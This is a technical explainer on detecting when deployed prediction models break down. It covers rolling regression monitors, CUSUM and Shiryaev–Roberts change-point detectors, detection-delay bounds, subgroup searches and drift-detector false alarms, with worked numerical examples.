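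The false-alarm probability follows from a counting argument. If nothing has changed, the largest t of all is about equally likely to occur in any window. The probability that it occurs during monitoring is therefore the share of windows that belong to the monitoring period:

False-alarm probability = (E − T − m + 1) / (E − 2m + 1)

where T is now the last month of training and E the last month of monitoring. With T = 400 and m = 30, the probability is 20% if monitoring ends in month 520 and 40% if it ends in month 680. An operator who wants fewer false alarms has to find more training data or stop sooner.

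A second rule, SEQ, uses a lower threshold, such as the level that only 10% of training windows exceed. It raises an alarm when t stays above that level for longer than it ever did in training. SEQ cannot raise an alarm as early as MAX can. In simulations, SEQ was better at detecting weak effects that had begun well before monitoring, and MAX was better at detecting strong or recent ones.

Both rules work best if the feature had no effect during training. When Harvey and colleagues added a 15-month predictive regime to the simulated training data, the highest training t-statistic rose, which made the monitor less sensitive. The false-alarm rate roughly halved, from 10% to 5% in one setting, and the detection rate generally fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. A developer who trains on a long history may unknowingly include a similar period and have the same problem.

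They then applied the monitor to US data from December 1974 to December 2015, as if an investor had started monitoring in January 2000. The 20 predictors were ten financial and economic variables and ten technical trading signals, which depend only on past prices and trading volumes. Over the whole sample, no predictor explained even 1% of the variation in returns. The monitor nevertheless raised alarms, including these from MAX with a 30-month window:

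| Predictor | First alarm | False-alarm probability by then | Estimated regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | February 2001 | 5.5% | September 1998 to March 2001 |
| Long-term interest rate | April 2003 | 14.2% | November 2000 to November 2004 |
| Short-term interest rate | March 2011 | 35.8% | October 2008 to March 2011 |

A correct alarm can come too late to be useful. The estimated regimes for the financial and economic variables generally ended around the time of the alarm. The one for the dividend-price ratio ended a month after it, and the one for the short-term rate ended in the same month. The true regimes may have been shorter, because the estimates include every month in the windows that triggered the alarm. When Harvey and colleagues switched from the average forecast to the newly detected predictor after each first alarm, the accuracy of most forecasts barely changed,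 and no improvement was statistically significant.

Many of the alarms may also be false. By the end of 2015, the formula gives a false-alarm probability of over 40% for each predictor, and one can compare the number of predictors with at least one alarm with the number expected by chance:

| Window | Predictors with a MAX alarm (of 20) | Expected if none had any effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 8 | About 8 |
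| 30 months | 13 | About 9 |
| 60 months | 16 | About 10 |

The shortest window produced no more alarms than chance would. The longer windows produced more, but many of the predictors are closely related, so their alarms are not independent evidence. Harvey and colleagues say they do not expect anyone to run the monitor over such long windows in practice. The early alarm for the dividend-price ratio is more convincing than the later ones.

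The trading signals caused another difficulty that operators of AI systems are likely to meet. Each signal is either on or off, and t is undefined in any window where the signal does not change. This happened often with short windows during training, leaving fewer values of t for setting the threshold. Harvey and colleagues recommend windows of at least 60 months for these signals. A fully dormant feature provides no training values of t, so the method cannot set a threshold for it.

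Demetrescu and colleagues replace the rolling window with the CUSUM detector, which lets the user choose the false-alarm probability separately from the length of training. To handle slow-moving predictors, they replace z with a weighted sum of the predictor's past changes that gives less weight to older changes. They also allow for changes in volatility by replacing t/T in the boundary with an estimate of the variance accumulated so far, relative to the variance accumulated in training.

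In the simulations, the best CUSUM version generally detected a new regime more often and sooner than MAX or SEQ, with the largest advantage for the slowest-moving predictors. A rolling window keeps including months from before the change, which delays the alarm. But the fastest CUSUM version far exceeded its 20% false-alarm target when volatility rose during monitoring. A slightly slower version that does not smooth its variance estimates is safer because it stayed close to the target.

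With US data, they trained on 1965 to 1969 where available, monitored up to December 2024 and aimed for a false-alarm probability of 10%. The slightly slower version raised alarms for 7 of 40 predictors, when about four would be expected by chance. Four of the seven had an alarm between 1973 and 1975, around a stock market boom and crash. Another of the seven, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, had an alarm from December 1985 to September 1987.

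None of the three CUSUM versions raised an alarm for the dividend-price ratio, the variable that had produced Harvey and colleagues' most convincing alarm. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the training periods differ and the CUSUM boundary had been widening for three decades by 2001. But they show how much the answer can depend on the choice of monitor, even for a well-studied variable.

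### Monitoring losses when no feature is under suspicion

If the operator has no candidate feature, the alternative is to test whether the model's errors have grown. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi developed a test of this kind in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (2009). They define the *surprise loss* as the loss on a later forecast minus the average loss over the period used to fit the model:

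Surprise loss = L_later − L̄_fitting

The test averages the surprise losses and divides the result by its standard error. If the ratio is large and positive, the forecasts have broken down. Giacomini and Rossi found such a breakdown in forecasts of US inflation from the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment.

The comparison needs a correction because models fit their own training data better than new data. For a linear regression with k coefficients, n cases and noise variance σ², the expected squared loss on similar new cases exceeds the training loss by about 2kσ²/n even when nothing has changed. Giacomini and Rossi correct for this overfitting. For a large neural network, which may nearly memorise its training data, it is safer to replace the training loss with the loss on held-out cases from the same period.

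The breakdown test looks back over a complete history of forecasts. Rombouts and Wilms (2024), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Forecasts for Platform Data Streams*, wanted something that could run every day. They worked with data from Stuart, a delivery platform, on demand in 32 areas of London. At the end of each day, a model forecast demand for every quarter-hour of the next day, 60 forecasts per area. Their monitor works as follows:

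1. Compute the day's 60 losses once the true demand is known.
2. Use an ordinary two-sample t-test to compare their average with the average loss in a reference set of earlier days.
3. If the difference is significant at the 5% level, retrain the model on the latest 180 days and start a new reference set.
4. Otherwise keep the model and add the day's losses to the reference set.

This is the repeated one-off test that Chu and colleagues warned against. In simulations without any change, it gave a false alarm in about 7% of tests, or about once every 14 days. Rombouts and Wilms accept this rate because a false alarm only triggers an unnecessary retraining, which takes about five minutes per area for a random forest (an average of many decision trees). The rate would be too high if a person had to investigate every alarm.

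They evaluated the monitor from August 2019 to March 2021, a period that included the first Covid-19 lockdown. The error in the table is the absolute difference between forecast and actual demand as a percentage of their sum, averaged over all areas:

| When the random forest is retrained | Average error |
|---|---|
| Every day | 22.96% |
| After a daily loss test at the 5% level | 24.96% |
| After a daily loss test at the 1% level | 25.34% |
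| After an alarm from Pelt, a standard change-point algorithm | 27.14% |
| Every six months | 30.48% |
| No model (demand at the same time last week) | 28.28% |

A model that the platform left alone for six months did worse than copying last week's demand, so monitoring or frequent retraining was clearly worthwhile. It is less clear that the daily test detects change well. At the 5% level, it triggered an average of 123 retrainings per area in 582 days, or about one every five days. At the simulated false-alarm rate, about 40 of those would have happened even if nothing had changed. Pelt found only 8 to 21 changes across the areas and the three types of model tested. Rombouts and Wilms attribute much of their monitor's advantage to its more frequent retraining, but their benchmarks do not include retraining on a fixed five-day schedule, which would have shown how much the timing of the alarms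 contributed. The stricter 1% test cut the number of retrainings to 72 and raised the error by only 0.38 percentage points, which suggests that many of the extra retrainings at the 5% level achieved little.

### Features that nobody recorded

Unlike a test of the losses, the regression can identify the feature responsible, but only if someone has recorded z for each case and thought to test it. A delivery firm that does not log which depots are open, for example, has no z to put in the regression.

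The analyst also has to guess the form of the effect. Suppose the outcome in the linear example changes to y = 2x + 3xz + e, so that z raises the outcome when x is +1 and lowers it when x is −1. The residual variance rises from 1 to 10, as in the original omitted case, but a regression of the residual on z alone still gives c = 0 because the two effects cancel. A regression on the product xz would detect the change. But checking every such product requires many tests, since 50 features already form 1,225 pairs, and each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm.

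Even if c has really changed, z itself may not affect the outcome. For example, depots may close on days with heavy snow, and the snow, rather than the closures, may delay the vans. Adding depot closures to the model would then improve its forecasts for as long as closures and snow went together, but the firm would have added a proxy for snow instead of snow itself.

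## Running a change-point detector and estimating its delay

The monitors of Chu and colleagues and of Demetrescu and colleagues keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, but become less sensitive the longer they run. An operator who expects to monitor a system for years can instead accept false alarms if they are rare enough. The usual measure of how rare they are is the *average run length*, the expected number of cases before a false alarm when nothing has changed. With an average run length of 10,000 and 1,000 labelled cases a day, the operator would investigate a false alarm about every ten days.

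### The CUSUM algorithm

E. S. Page proposed the standard detector of this kind in 1954, for industrial quality control. It is also called CUSUM, but unlike the monitors above it resets. The operator specifies two distributions, f₀ for cases before the change and f₁ for cases after it. Each new case x then contributes its log-likelihood ratio,

ℓ(x) = ln[ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ]

which is positive if x is more probable after the change than before, and negative if it is less probable. The score W starts at zero, and the detector updates it with every case:

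Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ))

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h.

Suppose a model normally makes errors in 5% of cases and the operator wants to detect a rise to 20%. Each error adds ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39 to the score, and each correct answer adds ln(0.80/0.95) = −0.17. With a threshold of 3, a short sequence might go like this:

| Case | Result | Added | W afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
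| 1 | Correct | −0.17 | 0 (reset) |
| 2 | Error | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 3 to 11 | Nine correct | −1.55 | 0 (reset) |
| 12 | Error | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 13 and 14 | Two correct | −0.34 | 1.04 |
| 15 | Error | +1.39 | 2.43 |
| 16 | Correct | −0.17 | 2.26 |
| 17 | Error | +1.39 | 3.64 (alarm) |

The detector raises an alarm at case 17. Its score was last at zero after case 11, so the change most likely began at case 12. An operator investigating the change should start there.

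A threshold of 3 is low. If the error rate stays at 5%, this detector raises a false alarm about every 370 cases. If the rate rises to 20%, the detector takes about 20 cases on average to signal the change.

The reset prevents the sum from drifting far below zero, which would delay detection. At a 5% error rate, an average case lowers the sum by 0.094, so without resets the sum would be around −94 after 1,000 uneventful cases. If the error rate then rose to 20%, the sum would need about 670 cases to get back to zero. In *Reaction times of monitoring schemes for ARMA time series*, Aue, Dienes and colleagues (2015) compared CUSUMs with and without a reset. The two performed alike when the change came soon after monitoring began, but the version without a reset was slower when the change came later.

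### The Shiryaev–Roberts rule

W is the largest total of log-likelihood ratios over all possible starting points, so it reflects only the single most likely start of the change. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible start. Its score R begins at zero and follows

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ)

with an alarm when R reaches a threshold B. In the example, an error multiplies 1 + R by 4 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.84. R is 27 after case 12, 87 after case 15 and 300 after case 17, so a threshold of 150 would also give an alarm at case 17.

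This score makes it easy to guarantee a minimum average run length. If nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio of a new case averages 1, so R grows by 1 per case on average. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) use this in *Quickest Change Detection* to show that the average of R at the moment of a false alarm equals the average run length. R is at least B at that moment, so the average run length is at least B.

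The same guarantee applies to CUSUM. The largest term in a sum of positive terms cannot exceed the sum, so a CUSUM with threshold ln B never raises an alarm before a Shiryaev–Roberts rule with threshold B. A CUSUM with threshold h therefore has an average run length of at least eʰ. This bound can be very loose. For the threshold of 3, it is about 20 cases, while the actual average run length is about 370.

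Which rule is better depends on how one measures delay. Lorden's 1971 criterion takes the worst case over both the time of the change and the data before it. For CUSUM, the worst prior data are those that leave W at zero. Lorden showed that CUSUM nearly achieves the best possible delay when false alarms are very rare, and Moustakides proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (1986) that it is exactly optimal by this criterion. In *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (1985), Pollak used a milder criterion that averages over the earlier data and takes the worst case only over the time of the change. By that measure, the delay of the Shiryaev–Roberts rule stays within a constant of the best possible. If R starts at a well-chosen positive value instead of zero, the gap approaches zero as false alarms become rarer.

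*Sequential change detection revisited* (Moustakides, 2008) interprets Lorden's and Pollak's criteria in terms of an adversary who chooses when the change happens. Lorden's criterion fits an adversary who watches the data and picks the worst moment, while Pollak's fits one who cannot see the data. The basic Shiryaev–Roberts rule is also exactly optimal when the change comes after a long period in which the detector has raised many false alarms and restarted each time, which fairly describes a monitor that has run for years.

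In practice the choice between them matters little. Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, solved Pollak's problem for any required run length and found cases where no Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a constant threshold is optimal. If an error rate rises from 25% to 50% and the required run length is 2, the best such rule has a detection delay of 2 cases, compared with 1.5 for the optimal rule. But a run length of 2 allows a false alarm every two cases on average, which is too often for practical use. In tests with normally distributed data and a run length of 10, the best Shiryaev–Roberts rule was at most about 2% slower than Tajer's.

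### How fast any detector can be

The speed of detection depends mainly on how much evidence each case provides. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* D is the average log-likelihood ratio of a case that comes from after the change:

D = Σ f₁(x) ln[ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ]

where the sum runs over all possible values of x (for continuous data it becomes an integral). For an error rate that rises from p₀ to p₁,

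D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

After the change, the CUSUM score rises by D per case on average, so it reaches the threshold after about h/D cases. If the operator wants an average run length of at least A and sets h = ln A, which guarantees it, the delay is about ln(A)/D.

No detector can do much better when A is large enough. Tze Leung Lai proved this in general, and Veeravalli and Banerjee sketch the proof, which goes roughly as follows:

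1. If the average run length is A, there must be some point at which the probability of a false alarm in the next m cases is at most m/A. Otherwise, false alarms would come too soon on average.
2. Suppose the change happens at that point and the detector reliably notices it within m cases. By then the new cases have log-likelihood ratios that add up to about mD.
3. Data with a total of mD are e^(mD) times as probable after the change as without it. Without a change, the detector would therefore still raise an alarm on such data with a probability of about e^(−mD).
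4. This probability cannot exceed m/A, so mD must be at least ln A − ln m.

The delay m is therefore at least about (ln A − ln m)/D. For a given change, ln m becomes negligible compared with ln A as A grows, so the bound is approximately ln(A)/D.

For realistic run lengths, though, ln m is not negligible. If the score moves in small steps, a CUSUM has approximately

A ≈ (eʰ − h − 1)/D₀ and delay ≈ (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ)/D

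where D₀ is the average amount by which a case lowers the sum before the change. The last column of the table uses these formulas to estimate the delay when the operator lowers the threshold until the average run length is exactly 10,000.

| Change | D | ln(A)/D for A = 10,000 | Delay with a tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate rises from 5% to 20% | 0.140 | 66 | 42 |
| Error rate rises from 5% to 8% | 0.0081 | 1,140 | 410 |
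| Residual starts to depend on z, detector uses z | 0.020 | 460 | 220 |
| Residual starts to depend on z, detector uses only the residual | 0.00039 | 23,600 | 2,700 |

In the last two rows, the residual is normal noise with variance 1 before the change and 0.2z plus the same noise afterwards, where z is a standard normal feature. A detector that uses z can look for this relation, so D is 0.2²/2 = 0.02. Without z, a detector can only detect the rise in variance from 1 to 1.04, so D is (0.04 − ln 1.04)/2 = 0.00039. Recording z therefore cuts the delay by a factor of about 50 with the guaranteed threshold and about 12 with tuned thresholds. Even the smaller reduction is far more than choosing between CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts could achieve.

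The 23,600 in the last row is roughly the delay at the guaranteed threshold of 9.21, which in this case gives an average run length of about 26 million. It is not a lower limit, because a detector that raised alarms at random, once every 10,000 cases on average, would have an average delay of only 10,000. The guaranteed threshold is therefore safe, but it can make detection of small changes much slower than necessary. An operator with enough data from a stable period should simulate the detector on it and lower the threshold until false alarms are as frequent as is acceptable. The worst-case delay is just as easy to simulate by starting each run at W = 0 with data from f₁, because a CUSUM is slowest when its score is zero at the time of the change.

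All these delays are averages, and single runs can differ a lot from them. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) simulated normal data with variance 1 whose mean rose from 0 to 0.1 at case 500. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised the alarm 60 cases after the change, although the average delay for such a detector is over 200. With a threshold of 1, it raised a false alarm on the same data at case 112.

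### Rare false alarms are cheap, small changes are expensive

Raising A tenfold adds only ln 10 = 2.3 to the guaranteed threshold. If errors rise from 5% to 20%, this adds about 16 cases to the delay. If they rise only to 8%, it adds 285, which is 25% of the original 1,140. False alarms become exponentially rarer as the threshold rises, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. The trade-off is worse when the evidence is extremely weak. For the detector without z, tuning the threshold for a run length of 100,000 instead of 10,000 raises the delay from 2,700 to about 7,100 cases.

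The size of the change matters much more, because D is roughly proportional to its square. If the coefficient on z is 0.1 instead of 0.2, D falls from 0.02 to 0.005 and ln(A)/D rises from 460 to 1,840. Without z, the increase in variance is the square of the coefficient, so D depends on the coefficient's fourth power, and halving the coefficient makes the delay about sixteen times as long. Nie and Yue (2026), in *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features*, found the same square relation for a much more complex signal based on the geometric shape of recent data. The best achievable delay for that signal is of the order of ln A divided by the squared distance between its averages before and after the change.

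Halving the smallest change that a detector has to catch can lengthen the detection delay more than making false alarms a thousand times rarer. An operator should therefore decide how small a change is worth acting on before deciding how many false alarms to tolerate.

### If the size of the change is unknown

CUSUM needs the post-change distribution f₁, but operators rarely know how bad a failure will be, and a wrong guess can disable the detector. The score of the CUSUM designed for a rise to 20% climbs on average only if the error rate exceeds about 11%. If the rate rises to 8%, each case still lowers the score by 0.047 on average, so the detector will raise an alarm only after a chance run of errors.

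Designing the detector for too small a rise is a much less serious mistake than designing it for too large a one. With the guaranteed threshold for A = 10,000, a CUSUM designed for a rise to 8% takes about 135 cases to detect a rise to 20%, instead of 66. The simplest fix is therefore to design the detector for the smallest change worth acting on. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a general version, in which the operator lists all the plausible distributions and designs the detector for the pair that is hardest to tell apart.

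Another fix is to run several CUSUMs at once, each designed for a different size of change, and respond to whichever raises an alarm first. With k detectors, setting each threshold to ln(kA) still guarantees an average run length of at least A. Using three detectors to cover small, medium and large changes would add 1.1 to a threshold of 9.2, which increases the delay by about 12%.

A *generalised likelihood ratio* detector goes further and tries every possible size θ as well as every possible starting point k:

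Gₙ = max over k and θ of [ ℓ_θ(x_k) + … + ℓ_θ(xₙ) ]

A *mixture* detector averages the likelihood ratios over the possible sizes instead of picking the best one. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, both this detector and the one that picks the best size achieve a delay of about ln(A)/D when A is large, whatever the true size, as if the operator had known that size in advance. But neither usually has a simple update like CUSUM's, so the computation grows with the length of the record. The usual solution is to consider only starting points within a recent window. The window has to be at least as long as the delay for the smallest change of interest, or the detector will discard early evidence before it has enough to raise an alarm. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) proposes an alternative that needs less computation. It estimates the new distribution from recent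 cases and uses the estimate in an ordinary CUSUM update.

### If the change is gradual

A new feature often gains influence slowly, for example as customers adopt a product one by one. Each case then provides little evidence at first and more later. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, replace nD, the evidence from n cases after a sudden change, with the cumulative evidence g(n). The delay is then about the value of n at which

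g(n) = ln A

Suppose the coefficient on z grows by 0.0002 per case, so that it reaches 0.2 after 1,000 cases. The evidence from the n-th case is (0.0002n)²/2, so the total after n cases is about 0.0002² × n³/6. The total reaches ln 10,000 after about 1,110 cases, compared with 460 if the coefficient had jumped to 0.2 at once. The first 500 cases provide less than a tenth of that evidence, so even a perfect detector would miss the beginning of the change.

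Liang and colleagues fix this with a CUSUM that compares recent data with the expected path of the change, for every possible starting point within a window. If the operator does not know how fast the change will grow, a generalised likelihood ratio version also tries different growth rates. They demonstrate the method on the early phase of pandemic waves, when infections grow roughly exponentially. In the example with z, however, an ordinary CUSUM designed for a sudden jump to 0.2 would need only about 1,180 cases to detect the change, so the more complex method would hardly be worth the effort.

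A change that fades is harder to detect. For example, if users learn to work around a model's new weakness, the error rate may return to normal before the detector has enough evidence. Liang and colleagues show that if the evidence per case shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the total grows only like ln n and detection becomes extremely slow. For changes that arrive in distinct stages, such as a product launched in one country after another, Xie and colleagues describe versions of CUSUM that also search over the possible lengths of the stages.

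### If errors depend on each other

All the calculations so far assume that cases are independent. In deployed systems, errors tend to cluster, because the same user sends several similar requests or one broken data source affects a whole afternoon of cases. CUSUM counts each error in a cluster as separate evidence, even when they all share one cause.

Suppose an operator monitors residuals with variance 1 for a rise of 0.2 in their mean, using a threshold tuned to an average run length of 10,000. In reality, each residual has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, 0.25 with the one before that, and so on. What matters for a sum of such residuals is their *long-run variance*, which includes these correlations:

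Long-run variance = 1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3

Random swings in the score are therefore much larger than the operator expects. The average run length falls from 10,000 to about 470, so false alarms become about twenty times as frequent, even though the variance of each residual is exactly what the operator assumed.

The direct fix is to divide each log-likelihood ratio by 3 and retune the threshold, which restores the run length but raises the delay from about 220 cases to 490. The operator has to estimate the long-run variance from data. *A new approach for open-end sequential change point monitoring* (Gösmann, Kley and Dette, 2020) estimates it from the initial stable period only, so that a later change cannot distort the estimate.

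Long-run variance is difficult to estimate, so Aue and colleagues instead fit a time-series model to the stable period, use it to predict each value from the previous ones, and run the CUSUM on the prediction errors. In the example, predicting each residual this way leaves errors with a variance of 0.75, and the rise in the mean shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1. D is then 0.1²/(2 × 0.75) = 0.0067, a third of the original 0.02 and the same as with the direct repair. Neither method can recover the lost detection speed, because correlated cases contain less information than independent ones.

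When no simple time-series model fits, the operator can set the threshold by simulation. Nie and Yue cut a record from the stable period into blocks of consecutive scores, join randomly chosen blocks into new sequences and use these to find a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate. The blocks must be long enough to contain typical clusters. Simulation is often necessary even for simple kinds of dependence. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) studied data in which each value depends only on the previous one, and still had to calculate run length and delay by random sampling because the exact equations have no analytical solution.

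### If the baseline comes from too little data

CUSUM also needs f₀, which the operator has to estimate. Suppose a model made 10 errors in 200 test cases. The operator takes 5% as the normal error rate and tunes a CUSUM to detect a rise to 8% with an average run length of 10,000. If the true rate was 6.5% all along, the estimate is less than one standard error too low, which is common. But this CUSUM's score rises on average whenever the error rate exceeds 6.4%, so the actual average run length is only about 1,100.

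The operator can fix this by collecting more baseline data. For the gap between 5% and 6.4% to equal two standard errors, the operator would need about 1,000 baseline cases. Detecting a smaller change requires a more precise estimate of the baseline.

If more data is not available, the threshold has to allow for the uncertainty. The detector of Aue and colleagues compares the sum of k new values with the sum one would expect from m baseline values. If each value has variance σ² and all are independent, the variance of this difference is

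kσ² × (1 + k/m)

The k/m term comes from error in the baseline. That error contributes half of the variance when there are as many new cases as baseline cases, and more than half after that. Their threshold includes the factor 1 + k/m for this reason. The threshold limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, not the average run length.

A monitor that expands its baseline with every new case that does not trigger an alarm, as Rombouts and Wilms's daily monitor does with its reference set, risks absorbing a slow drift and failing to detect it. Gösmann and colleagues' method is safer. For every possible time of a change, it compares the average of all cases before that time with the average of all cases after it. The baseline for the earliest possible time is the original stable sample alone, and it grows for later times. In their simulations, this method detected changes more often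 than two established methods that always compare new data with only the original sample.

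## Watching many features and setting the alarm threshold

Each detector described so far monitors one stream of numbers. Operators usually don't know which feature is about to matter, so they have to monitor many features or subgroups of cases at once. If they did know, one detector on the cases that feature affects would be enough. Each extra detector can raise false alarms, so the thresholds have to rise, though by surprisingly little.

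### Searching a thousand subgroups

Suppose a model makes errors in 5% of cases, and a change then raises the error rate to 50% for 1% of traffic, such as customers with an outdated version of an app. The overall error rate rises only to 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 50% = 5.45%. The table applies the delay formula ln(A)/D from the previous section, with A = 10,000.

| What the operator monitors | D per monitored case | Threshold | Delay in monitored cases | Delay in all cases |
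|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 0.00021 | 9.2 | 44,000 | 44,000 |
| The right subgroup | 0.83 | 9.2 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 candidate subgroups | 0.83 | 16.1 | 19 | 1,900 |

The search in the last row runs one CUSUM on each of 1,000 subgroups and responds to the first alarm. Each subgroup contains 1% of traffic, and a case can belong to several. The operator adds the logarithm of the number of detectors, here ln(1,000) = 6.9, to the threshold, as with several CUSUMs for different sizes of change. Within a subgroup, each error adds ln(0.50/0.05) = ln 10 to the score, so four errors in a row reach the original threshold of ln(10,000) and seven reach the raised threshold of ln(10,000,000). Searching a million subgroups would raise the delay to only about 2,800 cases.

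The average run length counts only the cases that a detector monitors, so the same run length can represent different amounts of traffic in different rows. A run length of 10,000 cases corresponds to 10,000 cases of traffic for the overall error rate, but to a million for a subgroup with 1% of traffic. The search also guarantees an average of at least a million cases of traffic before any of its 1,000 detectors raises a false alarm. If an average of 10,000 were enough, the search's threshold could fall to 11.5 and its delay to about 1,400 cases.

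The delays are approximate, partly because the last error in a subgroup usually carries the score past the threshold, which can add as many as three monitored cases. The figure of 44,000 cases is much too high for an operator who tunes the threshold by simulation. The previous section's approximation for tuned thresholds gives the overall detector a delay of about 21,000 cases if its actual run length is a million, and about 3,500 if it is 10,000. The search is still about eleven times as fast in the first comparison and two and a half times as fast in the second.

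An operator with some idea of where trouble will start can do better by giving the likelier candidates lower thresholds. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes a version that gives each candidate k a weight pₖ, with the weights adding up to 1, and a threshold of ln(A/pₖ). Equal weights add the same 6.9 to each threshold as above. A subgroup that has failed before might get a weight of 10%, which adds only 2.3.

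Searching subgroups doesn't help if nobody recorded the app version or any feature related to it. In a subgroup based on an unrelated feature, such as the day of the week, the error rate rises to the same 5.45% as in the traffic overall, and the search only raises the alarm threshold. A partly related feature can still help. If the list includes a group with 10% of traffic that contains all the affected customers, the error rate in that group rises to 9.5%, and a detector designed for a rise of that size needs about 9,400 cases of traffic. A detector designed for an error rate of 50% would probably miss this smaller rise.

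In *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, Giobergia and de Alfaro (2024) ran such a search on a much larger scale. Their system, DriftInspector, lists every combination of recorded attributes that covers at least 1% of the training data. This gave 192,099 subgroups on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting people's incomes. DriftInspector compares the model's accuracy on each subgroup in a recent window with its accuracy in a reference window, and raises an alarm if any subgroup's t-statistic exceeds 5. They tested it by flipping labels in one randomly chosen subgroup at a time. DriftInspector missed 15% of these changes and raised false alarms in 1.6% of the runs without a change. DDM, a common detector that monitors the overall error rate, missed 25%, and five other overall detectors missed between 26% and 46%.

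The threshold of 5 is about right for this many tests. A normal variable lies beyond ±5 about once in 1.7 million draws, so 192,099 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm in about 10% of rounds. The subgroups overlap heavily, which probably explains why the actual rate was lower.

### Naming the subgroups that changed

Detecting that something has changed somewhere requires less evidence than identifying the subgroups responsible. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, ran a Shiryaev–Roberts detector on each of 100 simulated streams of normal data for 400 steps. A threshold of 8,000 limits one detector's false-alarm probability to 5% over that period, but with 100 detectors a false alarm was almost certain.

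The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the threshold by the number of streams, here to 800,000. On CUSUM's logarithmic scale, this adds ln(100), the same amount that a search would add. A less strict rule adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged streams. It flags the r streams with the highest scores, where r is the largest number for which all r scores are at least 800,000/r. Ten streams with scores of 80,000 would all be flagged, although none would pass the Bonferroni threshold.

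| Rule | Chance of any false alarm in 400 steps | Steps to name 80% of 10 changed streams | Steps to name 80% of 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Bonferroni | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |

The milder rule is faster, especially when many streams change, because strong evidence in some streams lowers the threshold for the rest. But a list with many correct names may also include some wrong ones. Bonferroni is safer if the operator shuts down a service in every subgroup on the list, while a few wrong names do little harm if engineers only use the list to decide where to look first.

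Dandapanthula and Ramdas also prove that no such rule can keep the share of wrongly named features low in every situation. Any monitor with a finite average run length eventually raises an alarm even if nothing changes, and every feature it names is then wrong. The operator can only limit errors relative to how long the monitor runs. The thresholds above do this for 400 steps, and the same guarantee over 4,000 steps needs thresholds ten times as high.

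### False alarms on the Adult data

Many commercial monitoring tools compare each day's inputs with a reference sample and use a default threshold. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five such detectors on the Adult data, which has 14 features. To count false alarms, Singh drew 30 daily batches from the reference data. To test detection, Singh gradually raised the age feature by 5 to 20 years over ten days. The detection rate is the share of days in the drift period that had an alarm.

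| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | False-alarm days out of 30, batches of 200 | Detection rate, age +5 | Detection rate, age +20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| Density difference (LSDD) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| Classifier (reference or new?) | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| Kernel test (MMD), default settings | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

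The population stability index, which is popular in credit scoring, sorts a feature's values into bins and adds up

(qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of reference cases and new cases in bin i. Singh used ten bins and the customary alarm threshold of 0.2. Even if nothing has changed, chance differences between the shares give an average index of about 9/n for a batch of n cases. That is 0.18 for a batch of 50, so ordinary noise is enough to set off the alarm, and 0.045 for a batch of 200. A fixed threshold of 0.2 makes no sense without a minimum batch size.

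The kernel test, which compares whole distributions through a measure of similarity between cases, gave almost no false alarms but missed the drift at every size Singh tried. Judged on false alarms alone, it would have ranked best of the five tests. Singh attributes its poor detection to the default kernel settings.

The exact numbers are less reliable than these two failures. Singh used one dataset, shifted one feature and repeated each test with only five random seeds. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level should give a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30 for a single feature, and on about half of all days if any of 14 independent features can trigger it. Singh reports an average of at most 0.4 days, which is hard to reconcile with either rate. The paper also says that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms, but its detailed results are identical with and without the correction.

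### When a change hits many series together

In a search for one affected subgroup, the other subgroups add false alarms. But if a change affects many streams at once, a detector can combine their evidence. For instance, a new version of a shared component may slightly raise the error rate for most of a company's customers. If m independent streams change at the same moment and each provides evidence D per step, the total is mD per step, and a detector that adds up the right streams finds the change m times as fast.

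Including streams that have not shifted can cancel this gain. Suppose 50 of 100 normally distributed streams shift by the amount the detector is designed to catch. On average, each unaffected stream lowers the sum of log-likelihood ratios by as much as each affected stream raises it, so the sum has no trend and the detector does no better than chance. One fix is to run a separate CUSUM on each stream and add up the scores. No score can fall below zero, which limits how much the unaffected streams can lower the total.

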